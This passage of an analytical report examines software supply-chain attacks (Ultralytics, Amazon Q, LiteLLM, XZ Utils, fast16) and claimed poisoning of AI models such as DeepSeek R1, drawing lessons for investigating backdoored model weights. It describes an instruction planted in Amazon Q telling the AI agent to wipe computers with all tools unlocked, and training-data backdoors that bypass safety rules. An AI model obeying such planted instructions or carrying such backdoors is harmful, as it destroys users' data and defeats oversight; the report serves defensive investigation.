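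On 7 December, two more malicious versions appeared, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time there was no signed record and no matching activity in the source. PyPI concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with an API token (a long-lived password for publishing packages) that Ultralytics had not revoked. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* describes the first two versions as also uploaded with a stored token, but PyPI's account is more reliable here because it is based on the registry's own records.

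Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that PyPI and an engineer who had worked on the signing system rejected this claim. The signatures correctly identified the workflow that built the package, but they could not show that someone had tampered with the workflow's cache.

Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, examined what each version did. The first two checked whether the computer ran Linux or macOS, downloaded a suitable miner, started it and deleted the file. Version 8.3.45 sent the attacker a list of files and the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Version 8.3.46 mined again, but only on Linux.

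The attacker had collected the stolen data on a free web service that showed it to anyone with the address, so Schulz and colleagues could read it. The page for Linux machines reached its limit of 100 messages in 43 seconds. The page for Macs held 96 messages but refused new ones, which means somebody had deleted four. The attacker may have been removing traces of earlier tests. Schulz and colleagues believe that 8.3.45 was a survey to help the attacker choose targets for the next miner. That is plausible, but the stolen keys would have been valuable even without another miner.

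Some security scanners also flagged Ultralytics' models on Hugging Face as malicious. Schulz and colleagues traced these alerts to an ordinary function call and found no sign that anyone had altered a model. The attacker had changed the code that runs the models, although TechTarget's headline suggested otherwise.

The evidence about the culprit is thin, and none of these reports names a person. Ultralytics traced the malicious proposals to a GitHub user in Hong Kong and blocked the account, but the attacker could have connected through a rented server there. The security company ReversingLabs noticed that the account had been inactive from late August until the attack, which might mean that someone had taken it over, but warned that this conclusion may be wrong. The mining commands that Schulz and colleagues published contain different wallet addresses for the first and last versions. One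 person could own both wallets, but the two rounds may also have been the work of different attackers.

### A wiping instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant. In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that contained an instruction to wipe the user's computer. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025).

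Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an attacker added malicious code to the extension's public source. The attacker used an access token in the extension's build settings that had more permissions than it needed. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The code reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

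Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* adds detail from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that preserves some information after users delete the original. On the morning of 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 posted a complaint that Amazon Q was deceptive and useless. About 12 hours later, the account edited a backup file in the extension's source, replacing a harmless command with one that started Amazon Q, let it use all its tools without asking for permission, and gave it the wiping instruction.

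Twenty minutes later, the same account changed the script that packages the extension. The new lines replaced one of the extension's normal files with the altered backup, but only when Amazon built a public version, so developers who ran a test build would have seen nothing unusual. The attacker also reused the description of an unrelated change by another account, perhaps to make this one look routine.

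Amazon released the infected version on 17 July. Someone removed the malicious lines from the source late the next day, and three people reviewed the removal, more than usual for this project. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story on 23 July, and AWS published its notice later that day. Amazon's developers had evidently already found the change, but AWS didn't explain in its notice what first alerted them.

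The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that a real attack could have done far more harm. Toulas also describes the code as a defective wiper meant to send a message. The angry complaint on the morning of the attack fits that motive, but does not show whether the syntax error was deliberate. Someone who tried to wipe computers and failed would also have reason to call it a protest. The condition that hid the code from test builds fits both explanations, because a protester would also have needed Amazon to release the code.

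The hacker's description of the break-in is also uncertain. They claimed to have proposed a change in late June "from a random account" and received administrator credentials in return. Zenity Labs searched the archive for activity by lkmanka58 on the project in June and found none. This does not disprove the claim, since the hacker may have used a different account. Zenity Labs also could not establish whether the other account belonged to an innocent developer whose work the hacker used as cover. The public knows the hacker only by an alias.

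### A credential stealer in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52.

A mistake by the attacker led to the discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company's engineers found the malicious version 1.82.8 after a computer crashed. An add-on for a code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts. That file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the computer ran out of resources. FutureSearch reported 1.82.8 to PyPI and later found that 1.82.7 was also malicious, although it did not contain the file that caused the crash.

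The malware searched for passwords, cloud-service keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but did not belong to LiteLLM. If it found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run software together, it also tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

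FutureSearch noticed that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no release matching version 1.82.8, which suggested that someone had uploaded the package directly. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reached the same conclusion. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they think the attacker got the publishing passwords through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran every time it built a release. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, and the scanner could read the settings that stored the passwords. A compromised version apparently stole them during a scan. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, to confirm the source.

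LiteLLM also checked whether the attacker had altered any of the previous 20 versions on PyPI. Its staff hashed each package, searched it for known signs of the malware, and compared it with the matching version of the source. They found nothing suspicious, and an outside security company reviewed the results. This comparison would miss malicious code already in the source, so LiteLLM checked the source as well and reported that it was clean.

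LiteLLM says the malware was available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, and puts the first user report one hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's timing is more credible, since PyPI received the reports and blocked the package. The difference matters to anyone using the time of installation to work out whether they were affected. LiteLLM advises checking anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00.

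PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) connects the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached another Python package, Telnyx, on 27 March. Its title attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. According to Akamai (2026), the group reportedly got into Trivy with a token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured GitHub workflow. The workflow used the same risky setting as in the Ultralytics attack. TeamPCP is a label for a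 set of linked attacks and does not by itself identify the people behind them.

### What the records reveal about entry and purpose

In these cases, investigators could narrow down the point of entry by checking whether the malicious code was in the public source and whether the project's own release process had published it.

| Malicious release | In the public source? | Published by the project's own process? | Point of entry |
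|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | No | Yes | Tampered build cache |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | No | No | Direct upload with a token |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Yes | Yes | Source changed with an overpowered token |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | No | No | Direct upload with stolen credentials |

The same approach would help the coding company in the payments case if its serving code were at fault. Its investigator could rebuild the serving program from the reviewed source and compare the result with the program on the server. If extra lines existed only on the server, the investigator should look at the build system and at who could copy files to that machine instead of reading the source's history.

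An attacker's purpose is easier to infer from software than from model weights, because the code can be read. Ultralytics' attacker wanted computing power and, in at least one version, credentials. LiteLLM's attacker wanted credentials, and the package was a good target because a program that uses it may well hold keys for several AI companies. Stolen credentials can also enable further attacks. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware in one package steals the password for publishing the next.

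The YOLO and LiteLLM attackers used the packages mainly to reach other people's computers. They could have made YOLO overlook certain objects or had LiteLLM alter the answers passing through it, but neither seems to have cared how the AI models behaved. The Amazon Q attacker instead wrote instructions in English and relied on the AI assistant to carry them out. The instructions clearly describe destruction, but to learn whether the attacker intended it, an investigator would need evidence from outside the code, such as private messages or earlier versions tested on the attacker's own computer.

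### Patience and selectivity in XZ Utils

These attackers moved within hours or days, but the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, took more than two years to plant. It is the best public example of how patient and selective an attacker can be, though it has nothing to do with AI.

An account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the project in 2021. Several other accounts with little history pressed the project's overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

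As PyPI notes, the malicious code was hidden in a binary archive, which people and security tools cannot easily review. The archive passed as test data. The step that activated the code was in the release package but not in the public source. Comparing the two would have exposed the difference, but release packages for this kind of software normally contain some extra generated files, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken the activation step for one of them.

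The backdoor became active only when someone built the tool for certain common types of Linux on a particular type of processor. It then targeted the program that handles remote logins, and accepted commands only from someone with the attacker's secret key. The signature trigger of Goldwasser and colleagues uses the same idea. The attacker evidently wanted secret access to a very large number of servers, but the intended targets are unknown because the backdoor was discovered before most systems had installed the new version.

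Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He was measuring the speed of other software and was not looking for an attack.

Jia Tan's identity is still unknown, and the best-known clues are the times of the account's commits, the recorded changes to the source. Git stores the local time and time zone of each commit. Almost all of Jia Tan's commits have China's time zone, but a few have time zones used in eastern Europe. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, who analysed the times in 2024, argued that the account's owner was probably in or near eastern Europe and had occasionally forgotten to change the computer's clock. Much of the work would fall within ordinary office hours in those time zones, and the account was active on Chinese holidays but quiet around Christmas.

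However, authors can enter false times in Git as easily as false names. A person careful enough to work under a false identity for two years might have planted the apparent mistakes as well. Even if the times are genuine, millions of people live in those time zones.

### The claimed poisoning of DeepSeek R1

Evidence is much weaker for alleged tampering with models themselves. Banerjee and Aarne present one case as proof that attackers already compromise the integrity of AI systems. They write that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing malicious text in public GitHub repositories. DeepSeek supposedly trained on the text, which let users bypass the model's safety rules.

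Their source is a post by Pliny and a co-author, *Poison in the Pipeline*, so the people who reported the poisoning also claim to have carried it out. The claim is plausible because companies collect public code for training, and Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But proving it would require showing at least that the text was public before the training, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that the training caused the behaviour.

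The first step is fairly easy to check in a repository's history. Checking the second requires DeepSeek's training data or a reliable record of it. It would also be good evidence if the model repeated distinctive phrases from the text without internet access. A chatbot with web search could find those phrases in the repository without having been trained on them.

A successful request is not enough to establish the third step, because people regularly get around models' safety rules with clever wording alone. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so an independent team could run the model offline and compare the supposed trigger with similar phrases that Pliny never posted. The team could then try the same phrases on a model whose training ended before the text appeared. If only R1 responded, and only to the posted phrase, the claim would be much stronger.

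The purpose of the attack would be clear enough, since the researcher announced it. The attack would also be unusual because the researcher wanted credit. Until someone publishes a controlled test, investigators should treat the reported attack as an unverified claim.

### Propaganda sites and training data

The Pravda network is a group of Russia-linked websites that publish propaganda in many languages. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists the network among four cases of data poisoning and reports that its material has reached open sources of knowledge, including some language editions of Wikipedia.

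He is more cautious about what happened next, saying that the material "may later" enter the training data of language models, or that AI systems may find it when they look up information for an answer. If a chatbot repeats a Pravda article it found through web search, the company can change the answer at once by blocking the site, but blocking will have no effect if the model learned the claim in training.

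An investigator can test whether a false claim comes from web search or the model's weights by turning off search and asking again. If the claim persists, it is probably in the weights, but the model may have learned it from another outlet that published the same story. To blame the network, the investigator would need to find its pages in the training data and show that removing them, and not other copies of the claim, changes the model's answer.

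Purpose is hard to establish here too. Propaganda sites aim to reach human readers and influence search engines, so the same articles would exist whether or not anyone meant to poison a language model. An internal plan or instruction that mentioned AI training would be much better evidence of intent than the number of articles. The public evidence supports the claim that the network spreads propaganda where AI systems might find it, but does not establish that the network has altered any particular model's weights.

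Hershkovitz's other cases show how few confirmed attacks there are to learn from. One was a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Another was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. The users did influence Tay, but the results were obvious, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

### An insider at ByteDance, and the absence of a proven state attack

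One company has confirmed that an insider deliberately disrupted the training of a model. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. Posts on social media had claimed that the sabotage affected about 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The company had an interest in playing down the damage, and outsiders have only its own account of the extent.

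No public evidence shows that a state has altered the weights of a deployed AI model. The Pravda network's links to Russia concern publishing propaganda. Jia Tan may have worked from eastern Europe, but that would not prove that a government was involved, let alone connect one to an AI model.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in degrading AI models at present. They note that past state sabotage targeted weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and that AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect this to change as governments come to depend on AI. They define sabotage narrowly, as making a model worse, and their argument applies less well to backdoors, because hidden access to widely used software could already be valuable to a state.

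### Why successful sabotage may leave no report

Cases reach the public when something goes wrong for the attacker or the attacker chooses to speak. The miner in Ultralytics used enough computing power to get users banned. The credential stealer in LiteLLM crashed a computer because of a programming error. The XZ backdoor made logins noticeably slow. Amazon's developers found the malicious code themselves, but the hacker later described the attack to a journalist. The DeepSeek claim comes entirely from the people who say they did it.

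The available reports are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of attack happens. Suppose, hypothetically, there are 100 noisy attacks, such as hidden miners, and 100 subtle ones, such as models that occasionally write weak login code. If victims discover 90% of the noisy attacks and 5% of the subtle ones, only five of the 95 reports will concern subtle sabotage. A reader would conclude that subtle sabotage was rare, although it made up half of the attacks.

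Tampering with models may also be under-reported for practical reasons. Anyone could compare the Ultralytics package with its source, but few people outside an AI company can compare a model with the data and training program that produced it. A customer who receives weak code from an AI assistant would probably blame an ordinary mistake and correct it. A company that found a backdoor might not disclose it.

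This doesn't mean that hidden sabotage is common. If 20 deployed models had backdoors, each with a 5% chance of being discovered, there would be a 36% chance of no reports. But there would also be no reports if nobody had tampered with a model.

Checks that do not depend on a symptom give better evidence. LiteLLM did such a check when it inspected its 20 earlier releases, which had shown no particular problem. A developer could do the same for models by regularly comparing randomly chosen deployed copies with the signed originals. This would catch swapped or edited weights even if no customer had noticed a problem, but it would not catch poisoned training data.

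## How analysts worked out the purpose of the fast16 sabotage malware

fast16 did not attack AI. It is a piece of malware from 2005 that altered the results of physics simulation software, and security researchers first described it publicly in 2026. It is nevertheless a detailed public example of how analysts can infer the purpose of a silent change to a computation. The simulation programs kept running, only certain numbers were wrong, and nobody has admitted writing it.

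### A driver with an odd piece of arithmetic

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes how researchers at the US security company found the malware while searching old malware collections for early uses of Lua, a small programming language that several state-built spying tools contain. The search turned up a Windows program dated 30 August 2005. The developers' tools had left a line of text in it that pointed to a second component, fast16.sys. This was a driver, a program that runs inside the operating system with almost unlimited rights.

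The name fast16 was already known from a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had entered, with advice on how to react. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggested that a state was involved but did not show what the driver did.

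The driver intercepts programs as Windows reads them from the disk and can change their code on the way into memory. The file on the disk stays the same, so an investigator who removed the disk and hashed the simulation program on a clean computer would find nothing wrong. The driver checks only programs that carry a label from Intel's compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run. It compares their code with 101 rules, each describing a short sequence of bytes. When a sequence matches, the driver either records a memory address for later use or inserts a jump to the attacker's code.

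Most of the rules dealt with ordinary machine code for redirecting a program, which is common in malware. But one inserted block was a long series of floating-point instructions (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) that scaled the values in three lists. SentinelOne concluded that the attacker wanted to falsify numerical results, because the block did nothing useful for theft or access, such as copying files, collecting passwords or opening a connection.

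The way fast16 was delivered showed malicious intent before anyone knew its purpose. The program copied itself across a network and would not install if it found any of 18 security products. A software company might also change a calculation to correct a mistake, but it would hardly deliver the correction this way.

### Finding software that the rules matched

Whoever wrote the rules must have had copies of the target programs to take the byte sequences from. SentinelOne turned the rules into search patterns and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. A single match would have been weak evidence, because compilers often produce the same short sequences in unrelated programs.

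The matching files all came from software for precise engineering or scientific calculations. SentinelOne named three candidates: LS-DYNA 970, a US program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water. These programs suggest different purposes, from disrupting weapons research to weakening buildings.

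The dates of the files make PKPM the weakest candidate. The matching copies of LS-DYNA and MOHID, from 2003 and 2002, are older than the driver, which dates from 19 July 2005. Every PKPM file that SentinelOne could date was newer than the driver, the earliest from December 2005, so the attackers could not have copied byte sequences from those files. Older versions of PKPM may have contained the same code, so the dates don't rule PKPM out.

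Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis that appeared a few days later, shows how much an analyst could learn from the code alone. According to the analysis, the inserted block waits until some quantity in the simulation has reached five times an earlier value. The block then leaves the simulation's numbers unchanged below one threshold, reduces them linearly above it, and holds the result constant beyond a second threshold.

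The settings included the numbers 60 and 48 and a constant of 19.0, all apparently in the same unit, but Reversemode could not tell which. Reversemode guessed that fast16 exaggerated the strength of a material, so that engineers would trust something that would break early. Later work agrees well with Reversemode's description of the curve, but not with the guess about fast16's purpose.

### The conditions for tampering

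Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified another, a similar program called AUTODYN. Symantec's analysts also worked out what has to happen in a simulation before fast16 changes anything. In LS-DYNA, one of its methods requires three conditions:

1. The user has chosen one of three formulas that describe how high explosives behave.
2. Certain values in the simulation have reached five times their starting level.
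3. The density of the material has reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³).

The malware then lowers the calculated stress in the material, which is mostly pressure in this kind of simulation. The method for AUTODYN is similar, but one of the three formulas it accepts describes an ideal gas and is not specific to explosives.

Each condition excludes some of the software's ordinary users. A car maker simulating a crash does not normally need a formula for high explosives. An engineer planning a demolition might, but concrete and steel are far less dense than the required 30 g/cm³. Steel has a density of about 8 g/cm³, lead 11, uranium 19, and osmium, the densest natural metal, 22.6. A simulated material can exceed 30 g/cm³ only under enormous pressure, and uranium would have to shrink to about 63% of its normal volume.

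In an implosion bomb, explosives around a uranium core compress it with an inward shock wave. Neutrons escaping from one uranium nucleus are then more likely to hit another and split it, which releases more neutrons. If the core becomes dense enough, it reaches supercriticality, a state in which the chain reaction grows very rapidly. Designers use simulations to check whether the explosives will compress the core enough. According to Symantec, uranium can reach 30 g/cm³ only through the shock compression of an implosion device.

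The physicist David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, helped Symantec interpret the settings. In their own analysis, carried in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, they regard the check for explosives as a way of narrowing the search and the dense material as the real target, because it is far denser than the metals that commercial users of these programs usually study. Reversemode's unexplained 19.0 also makes sense if the unit is g/cm³, because 19.0 g/cm³ is about the normal density of uranium.

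However, density alone does not conclusively identify a material. Tungsten and gold have densities of about 19.3, one form of plutonium has a density of nearly 20, and a simulation could compress any of them past 30. The case for uranium depends on the settings as a whole and on there being few reasons to compress such dense metals so much with explosives. The density threshold also cannot confirm the institute's belief that the uranium was weapon-grade, because natural and weapon-grade uranium differ in density by only about 1%.

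### How much fast16 changed the results

In LS-DYNA, the reduction starts at 30 g/cm³ and follows a straight line that would reach 1% of the true value at 60. Between those densities, the share of the true value that remains is

share = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30.

At 33 g/cm³, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901, so the program uses about 90% of the true value. The simulation does not have to reach 60 g/cm³, because the attackers used that density only to set the slope. For AUTODYN, they chose different slopes for different versions.

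| Program and end point of the line | Share left at 31 g/cm³ | At 33 | At 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA, 1% at 60 g/cm³ | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| AUTODYN, 42% at 60 | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| AUTODYN, 10% at 47 | 95% | 84% | 68% |
| AUTODYN, 8% at 48 | 95% | 85% | 69% |
| AUTODYN, 10% at 40 | 91% | 73% | 46% |

Because the line starts at 100%, a graph would show no sudden drop for an engineer to notice, which suggests that the attackers wanted to hide the change. They did not always take such care. Symantec describes another method in fast16 that cuts certain values to 10% as soon as an input lies between 30 and 65.

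In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter reports that Albright told her engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1% to 5% unusual. By the formula above, the reduction in LS-DYNA passes 5% at a density of about 31.5 g/cm³. An experienced designer could well have seen that something was wrong, unless the simulated cores barely exceeded the threshold.

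### What the designers were meant to believe

It is less clear whether fast16 made a bomb design look worse or better than it was. Zetter, who interviewed two of Symantec's researchers, reports that the false figures showed too little pressure for supercriticality, so that engineers would think a working design had failed. They might then have needlessly added explosives or changed their calculations.

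But when Symantec tested the tampering on a simulation of compression to 33 g/cm³, the material became *more* compressed than it should have. Pressure inside a material resists further compression, so if the program uses a falsely low pressure to calculate the next step, the simulated core compresses too easily. A designer who looked at the density would then think the design worked better than it did, while one who looked only at the pressure might think it worked worse.

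The two readings imply different harms, because a team that wrongly sees failure wastes months improving a sound design, while a team that wrongly sees success may build a bomb that doesn't work. Albright doubts that the errors ever reached real hardware. He expects the engineers noticed the bad results and lost time and morale trying to fix them. His judgement is informed, but no known account from the victims supports it.

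Symantec leaves open how the false results were supposed to disrupt weapons work. They might have shown supercriticality when it had not occurred, or hidden it when it had. They might also have just looked inconsistent, because fast16 changed some values without adjusting others that depend on them. Any of these could have delayed a weapon. The evidence that fast16 was meant to disrupt simulations of nuclear explosions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how the disruption was supposed to work.

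### Ten versions and a closed network

The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Someone kept updating fast16 as the victims changed their software, which suggests that the operation lasted years and had a source of information about the victims' computers. A thief trying to infect as many computers as possible would have had no reason to do this.

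The groups are also out of order, with at least one older version of the software coming after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have blamed the new version for their strange results and gone back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for the old version too. If so, the order of the groups is the only evidence of how the victims reacted.

The evidence is weak, and Symantec itself calls it anecdotal. The argument assumes that the attackers added each group when they needed it and put it at the end of the list. A second team in the same programme might also have been using the older version all along. Researchers have found only one version of fast16, so they cannot compare it with earlier ones to see when each group appeared.

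The way fast16 spreads is another clue. It looks for other Windows computers, checks that their addresses belong to the local network, copies itself to them and repeats the process from each one. It does not try to reach the internet. Staying inside one organisation lowers the risk that an outsider will find the malware, but many spying tools do the same, so this behaviour by itself is weak evidence of purpose.

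Fast16's spread between computers is stronger evidence of its purpose when considered with the false arithmetic. An engineer who doubts a result may run the same simulation on another computer. A clean computer would give a different result and expose the sabotage, but if fast16 were on both, the results would agree. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne researcher, calls this "the right wrong answer" in an interview with Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*. A random hardware fault would be very unlikely to produce the same error on two machines.

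SentinelOne notes that checking the simulation results on a separate system would have defeated the attack. The victims would have needed a computer outside the infected network with its own copy of the software, which may have been hard to arrange in a secret weapons programme.

### Why Stuxnet's target was easier to identify

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel built to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, contained more specific conditions. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a frequency converter sets the speed of the centrifuge's motor. Stuxnet's best-known payload became active only if it found a large number of converters from two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian, running between 807 and 1,210 cycles per second. Another part of the malware was written for machines in groups of 164, the group size Iran used at its Natanz plant.

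Few industrial sites would meet the first set of conditions, and the Iranian supplier suggested which country the target was in. Analysts could then check the group size against what international inspectors had reported about Natanz. fast16's conditions describe a type of work but don't identify a country, because engineers could run LS-DYNA or AUTODYN anywhere and the density of uranium is the same everywhere.

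Stuxnet and fast16 both deceived the people who relied on the computers. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it damaged their machines. fast16 attacked only by producing false numbers, since it had no machine to damage.

### What points to Iran

The case for Iran as the target rests on what is known about weapons programmes in 2005. Zetter reports that intelligence agencies then believed Iran had an active programme, with teams simulating nuclear explosions. In early August 2005, Iran announced that it was resuming nuclear work it had suspended. The main fast16 program dates from the end of that month, but its development had begun well before, so the announcement cannot have prompted it.

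A US intelligence assessment concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Albright thinks a much smaller effort continued, using computer simulations instead of physical tests, which would have made the simulations more important to Iran and more attractive to a saboteur. If he is wrong, the attackers may have believed the work was continuing and prepared to sabotage a programme that had already stopped.

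There is also evidence that Iranian researchers used the software. SentinelOne pointed to reporting on Iran's suspected violations of Section T, the part of the 2015 nuclear agreement that banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) examines this modelling but relies largely on recent Iranian studies, which are weak evidence of which software was used in 2005. Albright's later statement to Zetter is more useful because it covers the period when fast16 would have been active. He said academic publications show that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were used in Iran at that time.

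Albright told Zetter that the target could have been North Korea or possibly Syria, although the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are "certain" it was Iran, a stronger claim than Albright's. The focus on uranium favours Iran over North Korea, whose first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. It is not proof, because density cannot fully distinguish uranium from plutonium.

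Some commentators were more confident before the technical evidence was available. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, stated on 30 April that somebody had deployed fast16 against Iran, although Symantec had not yet published its findings and no public report described an infected computer there. Someone probably did use fast16 somewhere, because it appears in the NSA's list and an agency has little reason to warn its hackers about a driver they would never encounter.

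### What points to the United States or an ally

The same entry is the main evidence about who made fast16. It shows that the NSA knew about the driver and told its staff to ignore it, which would make sense if the driver belonged to the agency or a friendly service. It does not show which of them wrote it. The list also covered other countries' tools, so the NSA could have known about the driver without owning it.

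SentinelOne found markers in the code from a change-tracking system common on Unix computers in the 1970s and 1980s, and argues that the developers were probably experienced engineers from a government or military environment. That fits a state project, but such habits were also common in universities and companies, and in more than one country. The developers' knowledge of nuclear physics is stronger evidence of a state's involvement, but it doesn't identify which state either. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not reply.

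The Chinese security company Antiy says without reservation that the United States created fast16. Its response to SentinelOne's report, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, praises the technical work but attacks the presentation. Antiy argues that SentinelOne published the report in April 2026, during tensions between the United States and Iran, to show off American power and intimidate US opponents. It adds that SentinelOne sells services to the US government and has former officials among its advisers and executives.

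Antiy offers no evidence that the government influenced this report, though it is right that a security company's interests can affect what it publishes and when. The timing also has an innocent explanation. According to Zetter, Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019 and failed to decipher it for years, until he and a colleague tried using AI. Antiy has its own interests too, since it has been in a public dispute with SentinelOne over the labeling of American hacking.

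The technical findings don't depend on trusting either company, because SentinelOne published the rules and file hashes, and others used them to repeat and extend the analysis. Their work contradicts parts of Antiy's account. Antiy treated all three of SentinelOne's candidates as targets and inferred that the United States wanted to undermine buildings and water systems as well as nuclear research, but Symantec confirmed only LS-DYNA among them. Antiy also wrote that fast16 often changed results only beyond the fifth or sixth digit, whereas Symantec's figures imply an error of about 10% at 33 g/cm³.

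Antiy improved on SentinelOne's account of the timing. SentinelOne dated fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Antiy and Zetter both note that preparations for Stuxnet were under way by 2005, and Zetter dates its installation in Iran to 2007. The two operations may therefore have overlapped. This makes it more plausible that they belonged to one campaign against Iran, but similar timing does not prove that they had the same author.

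### Which steps would work on altered weights

The most useful step to apply to AI models is asking whom each activation condition excludes. A density of 30 g/cm³ excludes nearly everyone who uses LS-DYNA for ordinary engineering. In the payments case, the name of the firm's private software library would similarly narrow the set of possible targets. Investigators can reason this way without knowing who the attacker was or how they introduced the change.

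Finding the condition would be much harder in an AI model. Symantec's analysts could read the instruction in the program that compares the density with 30. A model's weights contain no such instruction, so an investigator would depend on trigger reconstruction, and the condition it recovers may not have a cutoff as sharp as 30 g/cm³.

Symantec's comparison of true and false results could also be used on an AI model, provided the investigator has a known-good copy. The investigator could give both models the same requests, gradually bring those requests closer to the suspected condition, and record where the answers start to differ. For the login flaw, the investigator might start with a generic request and add details of the payments firm's code one at a time. Since a model's answers to the same request vary, the investigator would repeat each request many times and measure the rate of flawed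 answers instead of plotting a single curve.

SentinelOne's search through old software has no close equivalent for AI systems. fast16's rules had to match its targets byte for byte, so the researchers could use them to narrow the search to a few programs. A targeted edit or a poisoned model usually contains no comparable list of targets. An investigator with a candidate trigger could look for targets in a similar way by searching stored requests and public code for it, but a trigger that is an idea or a situation would have no exact text to search for.

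If attackers had to edit each release of a model separately, the order in which they supported new versions could be informative. Archived releases would show when each edit appeared and perhaps how the attackers responded to the company's changes. Poisoned data that stays on public websites could enter successive training runs without further work by the attacker and leave no such record.

Identical errors on neighbouring machines would be much weaker evidence of sabotage in an AI system than in the fast16 case. Each computer in the weapons programme should have been running sound simulation software, so a shared error needed a shared cause. Servers that run the same AI model normally have copies of the same weights, so they share any flaw in them, whether it came from sabotage or a mistake. Checking a suspicious answer on a second server is therefore no better a test than an engineer rerunning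 a simulation on another infected computer.

A weights file would also lack many of the traces that helped to date fast16 and suggest who wrote it. It has no compiler timestamp, no file path from a developer's computer and no old version-control markers. Investigators would have to look for comparable evidence in the systems that trained, stored and delivered the model. They might also need outside help to understand what they found, as Symantec did with nuclear physics. The payments firm's own engineers may be best able to explain why an attacker would want a particular login flaw.

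## Attributing an attack and the question of who benefits

Analysts could infer much about fast16's purpose from its code, but the evidence for who wrote it depends heavily on one leaked list. The investigator in the payments case may likewise learn what the login flaw does and which firm it targets, but not who planted it. Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their methods also suit tampered AI models, because evidence about the culprit usually comes from accounts, servers and people rather than the weights.

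### From technical evidence to a culprit

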